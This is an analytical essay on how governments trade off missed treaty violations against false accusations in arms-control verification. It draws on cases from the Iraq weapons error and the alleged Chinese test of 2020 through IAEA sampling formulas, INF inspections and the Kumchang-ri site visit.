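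A US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, a search team set up by the invading powers, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had made no serious attempt to revive its nuclear programme since. Troops found only munitions from before 1991. Iraq could not prove that its weapons were gone because it had destroyed many of them in secret and without proper records. The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to remain unsure whether Iraq still had them. The central accusation, that Iraq still had the weapons, was false, but Iraq had broken the missile limit and had failed to account fully for its past weapons programmes.

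This was by far the most harmful error in the record. Nearly 4,500 American troops died in Iraq. Iraq Body Count, a project that counts deaths using media and official reports, has documented well over 100,000 violent civilian deaths in the war and its aftermath.

The invasion of Iraq had a mixed effect on other countries' weapons programmes. In April 2003 North Korea said Iraq's fate showed that disarming through inspections invites war. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but its programme was already well advanced in 2003. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, after talks that had begun before the invasion.

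### China, June 2020

It is not yet known whether a recent US accusation of Chinese nuclear testing is correct. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. China and the United States have signed it but not ratified it, and it is not yet in force. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory.

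The CTBTO (2026), the organization that monitors for the test ban, confirmed that its network had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify events consistent with a nuclear test of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these were far below that level. The CTBTO said it could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. Eleven days earlier, it had said in a statement quoted in CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the earlier one might think it cleared China, which the network's data could not do.

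The United States explains the weak signal by saying that China set off the explosion in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling that muffles the seismic waves. Liang cites a US National Academies study that says decoupling might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock like that of Lop Nur, China's test site. American officials gave the event's magnitude as 2.75. By the formula that Sykes derived for the Kazakh site, that corresponds to an explosion of about 6.5 tonnes without decoupling. Multiplying by 20 to 40 gives 130 to 260 tonnes, which is within the range that DiNanno said China had prepared for. The alleged test is therefore physically possible. But the formula does not come from explosions this small or from Lop Nur, and a natural earthquake of the same magnitude would produce the same figures.

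Independent analysts could not settle the matter. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal whose compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves. An explosion can produce that pattern, but so can an earthquake, especially when only one good station has recorded it, so NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found no sign of a test that day in satellite images, though a covert underground test might not leave any. On-site inspections could have helped, but the test ban treaty allows them only after it enters into force, and nine of the required ratifications are still missing.

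The public charge came after the American decision that it now supports. In October 2025, President Trump had said that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States had observed its own moratorium on test explosions since 1992, according to Liang's account of March 2026. DiNanno mentioned Trump's announcement just before describing the alleged Chinese tests. China called the charge groundless and accused the United States of inventing a pretext. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) makes the opposing case. The US government had reported on Russian tests since 2019 and on possible Chinese ones since 2020, and the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee said that the CIA believed both countries had conducted them. Secret intelligence may therefore have influenced the policy well before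 the public heard about the alleged test of June 2020.

Whether China tested is still unresolved, though one government treats the doubt as a violation. If China did not test and the United States tests in response, the accusation will have had the effect the simple view predicts. If China did test, waiting for proof would let it gain useful data on small weapons.

### What the record leaves out

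These cases do not show how often each error happens, because historians count a cheater as compliant if nobody exposes the violation. Verification rarely exposed the violations described here. Iraq's programme surfaced after a lost war, and the Soviet one after an accident and a defection. Another case surfaced because East Germany's government was falling apart. Hafemeister recounts that the United States first learned of Soviet SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. There were 72 in three countries. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the INF Treaty took effect, and the United States called them a probable violation.

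Large violations are also more likely to be exposed, because a programme with thousands of employees has more chances of producing a defector or an accident than a few missiles in a warehouse. The known cases therefore probably make the typical missed violation look more serious than it is.

The record of false accusations is also incomplete. The accused state denies the charge whether or not it is guilty, and the accuser seldom withdraws it. It took an invasion to settle the question of Iraq's weapons. Charges that diplomats resolved in private may never become public.

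Suppose, for example, that governments have made ten errors of each kind, and that two of the missed violations and five of the false accusations become known. False accusations will then appear two and a half times as common, even though both errors were equally common. If the exposure rates were reversed, missed violations would appear more common by the same ratio, and nobody knows the true exposure rates.

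Ordinary compliance gets less attention than either error. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty, but by Hafemeister's count, the White House's 1993 report to Congress on the treaty had about four pages on violations, most of them procedural, and a fifth of a page on compliance. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) notes that less has been written about compliance with arms treaties than about negotiating and verifying them, and less still about why leaders choose to cheat. Most of the cases here are American accusations, partly because the United States publishes its charges and later declassifies some of the evidence.

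### Which cases led to an arms build-up?

| Case | Build-up | Connection with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear tests | None traceable to the charge | Both sides were already testing |
| Yellow rain | American chemical weapons from 1987 | One argument among several |
| Soviet biological weapons | Soviet Union only | The cheater exploited weak verification |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | None traceable to the charge | The accusation was correct |
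| Iraq before 1991 | Iraq | The cheater exploited weak verification |
| Iraq in 2003 | No arms race with the accusers | The accusation led to war |
| China, June 2020 | Undecided in March 2026 | The American pledge to test came before the public charge |

In both missed violations the cheater built up its forces, but the deceived states did not build the same kind of weapon in response. The United States had treaty commitments and little military use for germ weapons, and Iraq's programme came to light only after its army had lost. Neither case involved a state suddenly discovering that an equal rival was ahead in a weapon they both wanted.

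False accusations led to arms races less often than the simple view suggests. Yellow rain is the only completed case in which one may have contributed to a build-up, and that build-up was by the accuser. This is only weak evidence that false accusations are safe, because the United States and the Soviet Union were adding weapons for many other reasons throughout the 1980s, and it would be very hard to identify a few more added because of a false charge.

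## How much uncertainty have governments accepted?

Governments have to decide how much risk of each error to accept before they know how a case will turn out. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious events. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven.

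*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work and about the wording of the treaty, so a compromise of five might not have been enough. The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

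### Why seismology could not settle the number

Suppose that each year 45 earthquakes in the Soviet Union look like explosions, and that Moscow hides five secret tests among them. If inspectors chose among the 50 events at random, three inspections would give them a 28 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the tests, and seven would give them 55 per cent. (Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious events and do better.)

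Seismologists could estimate how many events would remain unidentified, but not whether a 28 per cent risk of exposure would deter Moscow or whether 55 per cent should satisfy Washington. In SIPRI's example, a government that wants a 90 per cent chance of detection would need 18 inspections a year, while one that expects even a 30 per cent chance to deter a cheater would need only four.

An inspection could also clear the Soviet Union after a false alarm, so the quota affected the risk of both missed violations and false accusations. But under either proposal, more than 40 of the 50 events would have gone uninspected, and most of the doubt would have remained.

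In the 1960s, the game theorists Kuhn, Dresher and Maschler worked on another problem with inspection quotas. As O'Neill summarizes it, an inspector who uses a visit to check a doubtful event has fewer left to deter a violation later in the year.

### From adequate to effective verification

Once the superpowers began to limit weapons they cared about, American officials needed a general standard for verification. President Nixon told his negotiators to seek "adequate" verification, and Congress wrote the word into law in 1977. According to SIPRI, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations considered a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any militarily significant Soviet cheating in time for the United States to respond effectively.

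Defense Secretary Harold Brown defended this standard with what he called a "double bind". He argued that cheating small enough to escape detection would not be worth the political risk, while cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time. This argument depended on both sides already having so many weapons that only a very large effort could upset the balance.

Negotiators also chose limits that were easier to monitor. The 1972 SALT I agreement limited missile launchers rather than missiles or warheads, partly because of what each side could monitor (Congressional Research Service, 1982). That made compliance easier to judge, but a state could comply and still put more warheads on each missile.

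The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification as its standard. Eugene Rostow, its first arms control director, wanted to begin with limits that mattered strategically and then devise whatever measures would make them verifiable. He also wanted to make ambiguous situations less likely. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains the new standard as emphasizing on-site inspection, and reports that the administration had concluded that the verification provisions of SALT II and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty did not meet it.

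In 1985 President Reagan went further and told Congress that strict compliance with every provision was essential and that his administration "will not accept anything less". That demand concerned Soviet behaviour, whereas "adequate" and "effective" describe monitoring, so a government can insist on full compliance and still accept that it won't detect every breach. People easily confuse compliance with monitoring. SIPRI recalls a senator who asked Brown how his wife would feel if he told her he had been "adequately faithful".

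| Standard | What the government wants | Missed violations | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Timely detection of militarily significant cheating | Accepts small ones | Relatively few, because the threshold can be high |
| Effective | The same, with fewer ambiguous cases | Fewer, if the other side grants more access | Fewer, if access resolves doubts |
| Strict compliance | No breach of any size | Tries to avoid all of them | Many, if the government lowers its threshold to catch small breaches |

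Under the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, the last standard can lead to frequent false alarms. The next table shows how often a government that wants to detect nine out of ten illegal tests of a given size would raise a false alarm over a legal test of exactly 150 kt. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier seismic examples.

| Illegal test to detect 90% of the time | False-alarm rate (factor of 2) | False-alarm rate (factor of 1.5) |
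|---|---|---|
| 300 kt | 25% | 2% |
| 200 kt | 68% | 46% |
| 165 kt | 84% | 79% |

Better instruments nearly eliminate false alarms if the government only wants to catch tests of twice the legal size, but they hardly help if it wants to catch every test that is 10 per cent over the limit.

The American definition of adequacy does not cover false accusations. O'Neill proposes defining effective verification as a high chance of accusing a violator and a high chance of not accusing anyone else, balanced according to the government's values.

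### The case for strictness

Small breaches may matter because of what they lead to. Some of the officials and analysts whom SIPRI quotes argued that a government that tolerates minor violations loses credibility when it objects to major ones. A cheater might begin with a trivial violation to see how others respond. And because "militarily significant" is a vague phrase, leaders who want to avoid a quarrel can always decide that the latest breach falls short of it, until the breaches together have become significant.

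Governments also have reason to avoid ambiguity. A doubt about compliance can make the next negotiation harder even if diplomats eventually resolve it, and a government with unclear evidence may be unable to agree on any response. A presidential commission on long-term strategy therefore called for agreements that would produce unambiguous evidence of any major violation.

O'Neill replies that the older standard was right to focus on whether the government could respond in time, and that the Reagan officials were wrong to focus on how certain it felt. As his earlier example showed, a better test can deter more cheating and still leave the government less sure what an alarm means. More sensitive monitoring can also reveal smaller things to argue about, so a government that used to dispute the number of missiles may start disputing their details. No available technology could guarantee certainty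 for any treaty then under discussion, so demanding no ambiguity about any clause was an attractive way for opponents to block them all.

In 1987 the Reagan administration listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations, and the Arms Control Association answered each charge. O'Neill counts six disagreements about facts, two about the meaning of treaty language, and two about both. No monitoring could have settled the two that were only about meaning.

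His reply is convincing against the demand for low ambiguity but less so against the worry about tolerated breaches, which concerns what a government does once it is sure of a violation. A government can protest every violation it has clearly established, however small, without lowering its standard of proof. The United States came close to this policy in its response to the Krasnoyarsk radar, a clear breach of little military value. As SIPRI observes, officials who compared treaties to contracts seldom mentioned that a court also requires proof before it finds a breach.

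Some critics of arms control wanted proof that the Soviet Union was hiding nothing, which no monitor can provide. One of them, Amrom Katz, remarked, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden", but this is true of any country by definition. Suppose a government puts the chance of cheating at 20 per cent and uses a monitor that detects 90 per cent of violations and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where there is no violation. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance of cheating falls to just under 3 per cent. Further searches that find nothing can lower it again, but never to zero.

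### The nuclear agency's numbers

The IAEA has put numbers on the uncertainty it accepts when it checks that states without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. It starts with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. Some of the agency's numbers changed between the 2001 and 2022 editions of its safeguards glossary.

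| | 2001 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | The same |
| Time to turn material into bomb components | From 7–10 days for metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium | The same |
| Time limit for detection | One month, three months or one year, depending on the material | An estimate of the time available on each route to a bomb |
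| Target detection probability | 90% ("high") or 20% ("low") | 90%, 50% or 20% |
| False-alarm rate | Usually 5% or less | Generally very small, "e.g. 1%" |

The time limits of 2001 were already a compromise. The one-month limit applied to plutonium and highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, but a state could turn these materials, in metal form, into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Inspectors who met the deadline might therefore arrive after the components were made, although the state would still need to assemble the bomb. The agency accepted longer delays for states where it had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear material.

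To choose how many items to check, inspectors use a formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and D is the fewest containers the state would have to empty to get a significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, so emptying four would be enough. Inspectors must check 88 containers for a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one empty one, 32 for a 50 per cent chance, and 11 for a 20 per cent chance.

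A state could instead take 40 grams from every container. Each would then be 2 per cent short, which might be indistinguishable from measurement error, so inspectors would have to set a threshold and accept some false alarms.

The problem is worse in plants that process plutonium in bulk. If a plant handles 800 kg a year and the standard error of its accounts is 1 per cent, or 8 kg, a diverted significant quantity is no bigger than a typical error. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, inspectors using the accounts alone would detect the diversion about 26 per cent of the time. Cutting false alarms to 1 per cent would reduce detection to about 9 per cent. The agency also uses cameras and seals, partly because of this weakness.

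A false alarm at the agency usually leads to an investigation, which does less damage than an accusation between rivals. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, model two surprise inspections a year at a nuclear facility and conclude that inspectors can ignore false alarms when scheduling visits. False alarms do increase the penalty needed to deter cheating, but only slightly, because the paper assumes that little is lost in clearing them up. That assumption would not hold for two nuclear rivals who accuse each other in public.

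The IAEA and the US government also treat suspicion differently. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed the existing friendship or hostility between states first among the factors that determine what verification is adequate. When the IAEA works out how a state could get material for a bomb, it considers the state's technical abilities and past cooperation with inspectors, but excludes judgements about whether the state intends to do so.

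Meeting the targets for declared material would not have exposed Iraq's secret enrichment plants before 1991. In the 1990s the agency therefore began to look for undeclared activities as well, and the IAEA (2022) describes a growing emphasis on the "State as a whole". The chance of finding an undeclared building is much harder to calculate.

### How large, how soon, how reversible

A government can tolerate a missed violation if the violation is too small to matter, if there is time to respond, or if the damage is reversible.

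Whether a violation is small depends on how many weapons each side already has. In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued that inspections should increase as arsenals shrink, because ten hidden warheads add little to an arsenal of 5,000 but a lot to one of 50. SIPRI objects that American demands for verification became stricter over the next two decades even though arsenals grew, perhaps because more weapons brought more fear. Wiesner's reasoning still explains how a missed violation would affect the military balance, but it did not predict how much uncertainty politicians would accept.

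Under one proposal to end the production of bomb material, monitoring would be adequate if it could detect secret production equal to 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. Production on that scale would hardly have changed the balance between the superpowers, but SIPRI estimated that it was enough for at least 1,000 bombs. Brown warned that a president who called such monitoring adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

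The time available for detection depends on how fast a cheater can build and how fast its rival can respond:

time available for detection = (significant amount ÷ rate of cheating) − response time

Suppose a country secretly builds 20 missiles a year beyond a treaty's limit, 50 extra missiles would matter, and its rival needs a year to respond. The rival then has a year and a half to detect the cheating. If it inspects at the end of each year, with a 60 per cent chance of detecting the cheating each time, only one inspection comes in time. If it could respond in six months, two inspections would come in time, and the chance of timely detection would rise to 84 per cent. Faster response can therefore make up for weaker monitoring, and it lets a government demand stronger evidence before making an accusation.

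Reversibility matters because some violations give the violator a permanent gain. A state can be made to destroy hidden missiles, but it keeps what it learned from a secret nuclear test. Daley similarly argues that detecting a prohibited AI training run after someone has copied the finished model reveals the violation too late to serve as a warning.

### What access costs

More access would seem to reduce both errors by helping inspectors find violations and clear innocent states, but it also exposes the inspected state's secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this transparency-security trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. In Daley's account of their argument, the trade-off is most severe when satellites aren't enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and prohibited work happen side by side.

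President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal would have let American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's territory. The United States was worried about a surprise attack, and the flights could have eased that fear. But SIPRI notes that the United States already had enough weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate information about where the targets were. The flights would have supplied that information, and Moscow rejected the proposal.

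A similar dispute arose in 1961, when the Soviet Union was willing to let inspectors watch it destroy weapons but not count the ones it kept. Inspectors can watch a state destroy 20 missiles without learning much about its defences, but to confirm that it has only 80 left, they may have to search the whole country. The Americans also had secrets to protect. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would want Soviet colonels in its secret workshops.

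Some weapons are easier to inspect safely than others. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, whereas the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector in a biotechnology plant may learn a good deal about legitimate products while looking for illegal ones.

An agreement is possible only if one side needs no more access than the other can tolerate. In 1963 one side apparently needed at least seven inspections and the other would accept at most three. Better seismology could have narrowed the gap. If only 15 earthquakes a year had looked like explosions, instead of 45, three random inspections would have had a 60 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the five secret tests, a better chance than seven inspections had with 45 such earthquakes.

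Better analysis doesn't always help, Daley argues, because it can also reveal more secrets from the same inspection data. The inspected state then offers less, and the other side, left with more doubt, asks for more access. That request makes the inspected state more worried about spying. Daley describes this cycle as a risk, and it is hard to tell how often it has prevented an agreement.

### How domestic politics uses doubt

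Within a country, people can use the same uncertainty to support different policies. Daley takes the example of decoupling, which means muffling a nuclear test in a large underground cavity, from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Decoupling was possible, but its usefulness depended on the geology, how hard the cavity was to dig, and whether other signs would reveal the test. The physics did not determine what standard of verification to apply, and the two sides chose different ones. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and treated any remaining risk as disqualifying. Supporters emphasized how hard decoupling would be and what would happen to a state caught trying it.

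Opponents have an advantage in this argument because they need to identify only one plausible way to cheat, while supporters have to answer all of them. SIPRI observed in 1985 that some states' demands for verifiability kept exceeding what any technically feasible and politically acceptable method could provide. If a critic opposes any limit on the weapon, meeting one objection may only lead to another. SIPRI notes, for instance, that three administrations gave the SALT agreements excellent compliance reports, and the Reagan administration then rejected them on the same evidence.

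An objection may still be sincere. A useful check is whether the critic can say in advance what evidence would be enough, and whether they would support the treaty if the monitors could provide it.

### How strong verification has been across treaties

Two analyses from Uppsala University compare how much uncertainty governments have accepted. Both came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so their figures are best treated as preliminary.

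*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections are automatic.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
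| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than treaties on low-risk ones, but there are large exceptions, notably biological weapons. Wan and colleagues think that political conditions explain these exceptions better than danger does, and that the treaties between Washington and Moscow scored well because both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand inspections. The Iran deal fits that explanation poorly because it had several parties and placed the nuclear limits on only one of them.

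The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, which they acknowledge by letting users change them. The scores also measure what a treaty provides for, not how often its monitors would miss a violation or raise a false alarm. The Antarctic Treaty's low score is odd because the treaty lets observers from its main parties visit any station at any time.

The other analysis, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues), covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 per cent have no provision for oversight. Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. The categories are loose, since the paper includes the SALT agreements in its account of independent inspection even though those agreements relied on each side's own satellites and other technical means.

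Governments can monitor compliance with a treaty even if it has no oversight provisions. The 1963 test ban was easy to verify from a distance, and the governments that signed the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 thought verification unimportant, according to SIPRI. The 40 per cent therefore includes some cases where governments accepted a great deal of uncertainty and others where there was little uncertainty. Both databases also leave out treaties that failed because the parties could not agree on verification, so they can't show how much uncertainty was too much for governments to accept.

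## How can an agreement limit the damage an error does?

Whatever error rates a government accepts, some of its alarms will be false, and the harm they do depends on how it responds. If it accuses its rival after every alarm, it can reduce false accusations only by raising the detection threshold, and then it will miss more violations. If it first follows up each alarm with a question or a visit, it can keep the threshold low and still make few false accusations.

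### Checking an alarm before acting on it

Suppose satellite analysts detect 90 per cent of violations and raise false alarms at 10 per cent of compliant sites. Inspectors then visit every site that sets off an alarm. They find 90 per cent of real violations and wrongly report one at 2 per cent of compliant sites. The government makes an accusation only if the inspectors confirm the alarm. As long as the two checks err independently, their rates multiply:

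detection probability = 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

false-accusation rate = 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2%

Of 1,000 compliant sites, the analysts flag 100 and the inspectors clear 98 of those. But missed violations rise from 10 to 19 per cent, because inspectors fail to confirm some of the true alarms.

The next table compares this procedure with other ways of using the same satellites. It assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for compliant and cheating sites.

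| Procedure | Detection probability | False-accusation rate | Inspections per 1,000 compliant sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse after every satellite alarm | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Raise the threshold and accuse after every alarm | 38% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Inspect after every alarm, then decide | 81% | 0.2% | 100 |
| Lower the threshold and inspect after every alarm | 88% | 0.6% | 305 |

A government that relied on the threshold alone to get false accusations down to 0.2 per cent would miss most violations. If it can also send inspectors, it can lower the threshold and catch most of the violations that the higher threshold would make it miss. But it then has to inspect three times as many innocent sites, and the other side has to let the inspectors in.

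Waiting for two alarms in a row also filters out false alarms, but an inspection provides new evidence and doesn't have to wait for the next round of monitoring.

### Why the two checks must fail for different reasons

In O'Neill's example, drilling for radioactivity after a seismic alarm is a nearly independent check, because whatever misled the seismologists is unlikely to mislead the drilling crew. Unusual rock can make an explosion look too large, and an earthquake can look like a test, but neither leaves fresh fission products underground.

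Other pairs of checks share flaws. Suppose that 20 of the 100 false alarms come from sheds that look like missile stores, and that the inspectors are only allowed to walk around the outside. They repeat the satellite analysts' mistake at all 20, and at one or two of the other 80. The false-accusation rate is then about 2.2 per cent, eleven times the calculated figure.

Deliberate concealment makes the two-stage process miss more violations. A request for access warns a cheater that someone suspects the site. If the cheater can clear the building before the visit, so that inspectors find only 30 per cent of violations instead of 90, the two stages together detect 27 per cent. The government that requested access may also trust a clean inspection too much. If it initially put the chance of cheating at 2 per cent, an alarm followed by a clean result should raise that estimate to about 12 per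 cent. If it still assumed that inspectors find 90 per cent of violations, it would put the chance below 2 per cent.

### Asking in private

The least intrusive second check is to ask the other side a question. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. They could discuss "related situations which may be considered ambiguous" as well as compliance, so either side could ask about something odd without alleging a breach.

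Two American commissioners described the Standing Consultative Commission's work in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), a secret hearing that the committee later published. One of them, Sidney Graybeal, said that privacy let the two sides clear up a puzzling activity before outsiders decided that the agreements were falling apart. By the time of the hearing, the United States had raised eight compliance questions and the Soviet Union five.

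| Question | Raised by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Were new silos at Soviet bases extra missile launchers? | United States | It accepted in 1977 that they were launch-control posts |
| Was a Soviet air-defence radar being tested against ballistic missiles? | United States | Soviet officials denied it, and the activity soon stopped |
| Why were 41 old Soviet launchers not dismantled on time? | Soviet Union admitted the delay first | It finished the work by a new deadline in 1976 |
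| Were shelters over American silos hiding something? | Soviet Union | The United States shrank them, then stopped using them in 1979 |
| Was the Soviet SS-19 missile too big? | United States | The two sides agreed on a definition in SALT II |

In the first case, private discussion kept a false alarm from becoming a false accusation. The radar case is less clear, because the Americans never established whether they had stopped a violation or an innocent practice that resembled one. The launchers were a real breach, but a public charge of cheating would have been misleading because the Soviet Union was late rather than deceitful.

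Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, had both led the American side of the commission, so they had reason to speak well of it. But American intelligence could see for itself that the radar activity had stopped, so the commission's record doesn't depend only on their word.

The commission did much worse in the 1980s, when the argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years. A 1986 Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, blamed treaty opponents in the Reagan administration for wrecking the one body that might have confirmed or disproved charges of cheating. For a later review of the ABM Treaty, the United States instructed its delegation to document its position on the main disputes but not to negotiate about them, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. That was defensible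 for Krasnoyarsk, where the breach was plain, but a commission can clear up misunderstandings only if both governments want it to.

### Inspections that accuse nobody

Talking settles little when neither side can check the other's answers, so the INF Treaty of 1987 gave each side a quota of short-notice inspections. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each could make up to 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. By June 1991, both sides had used all 60 inspections allowed in the first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Because inspections took place whether or not anyone was suspicious, an inspection did not imply an accusation.

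The inspectors didn't make accusations either. In the National Academies' *Challenges for the 1990s*, an official of the American inspection agency says he recorded his findings and sent them to Washington, where others judged compliance. At the start, inspectors from the two sides recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items the treaty limited, along with standard dimensions and weights, so later teams had agreed figures to compare against. A joint commission handled disagreements about procedure, and the State Department counted 16 amendments clarifying how inspections should work.

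The two sides conducted 1,391 inspections between 1988 and 2001, according to the Acronym Institute. But inspectors could visit only places the treaty covered, and they did not find the SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with hidden sites by letting any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, although it may shield unrelated secrets. The treaty organization's council can stop an abusive request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. On paper this is a much stronger second check than the INF quotas, but there is no public record of any government using it.

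One reason not to request an inspection is that the requesting government has to name a suspect. If the inspectors find nothing, that government has embarrassed itself and cleared its rival. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) adds that governments don't request these inspections when the suspected state's patron is a great power.

Syria had such a patron in Russia. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target, a research centre at Barzah. International inspectors had visited the centre in 2017 and reported nothing inconsistent with the treaty. An inspection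 might have resolved the doubt about the building, but it would not have shown who carried out the Douma attack, and Syria would have had time to move anything it was hiding.

The difference between the INF quotas and the unused right to challenge suggests that a second check works better when it is routine. The International Atomic Energy Agency's experience offers some support for this. Baker notes that the agency's inspectors investigate suspected secret nuclear sites much more often in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, because the political bar for a visit is much lower there.

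### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

North Korea let American officials inspect a suspect site in 1999, although no treaty obliged it to. It had promised the United States in the Agreed Framework of 1994 that it would freeze its plutonium programme. American analysts then noticed a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri (spelled Kumchang-ni in American documents). According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the site looked suspicious because its military construction crew had also built the country's main nuclear complex, the tunnels seemed large enough for a reactor, and nearby dams could have supplied cooling water.

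The suspicion about the underground site at Kumchangni became public before anyone could check it. FAS's *Kumchangni* reports a South Korean opposition politician's claim that the site would help North Korea make eight to ten nuclear weapons a year. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, who had worked on North Korea at the State Department, blamed the publicity on deliberate leaks by American intelligence officials who wanted to influence policy. He knew that North Korea put all sorts of things underground, and he urged the government to inspect the site before drawing conclusions.

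In November 1998 North Korea refused access to a suspect site on terms the United States could accept, reportedly asking for $300 million for a visit. Some members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil the United States owed under the Agreed Framework, which could have ended the agreement over a false alarm. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* describes the March 1999 deal that followed, which allowed a first visit in May and more visits later.

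Fourteen Americans spent most of three days at the North Korean site, measuring and filming the tunnels on a route they chose themselves. The official report, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), described mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. It concluded that the site did not "at present" violate the agreement. The tunnels were the wrong shape for a reactor, but North Korea could have rebuilt them to hold one, so an American team returned in May 2000 and found them still empty.

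The visit kept a false alarm from wrecking a working agreement, but the aid that followed set an awkward precedent. American officials insisted that they had not paid for access. According to NTI, however, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the inspection, worth about $300 million, the amount it had first demanded. If a poor government can get that much aid by digging suspicious tunnels, it has a reason to dig more.

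The inspection was also limited to one site. The inspectors were right about Kumchang-ri but learned little about the rest of the country. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb, and the Agreed Framework soon collapsed. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant.

### Measuring the same explosion

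The American and Soviet governments disputed the yields of Soviet nuclear tests and had no agreed measurement of them. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The solution was for each country to set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while scientists from both countries measured it.

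The United States and the Soviet Union first had to agree on how to measure an explosion's yield. As the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports, Washington wanted a system named CORRTEX, while Moscow preferred seismic measurements. For CORRTEX, a crew lowers a cable into a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. Their December 1987 agreement allowed both methods on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons. The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

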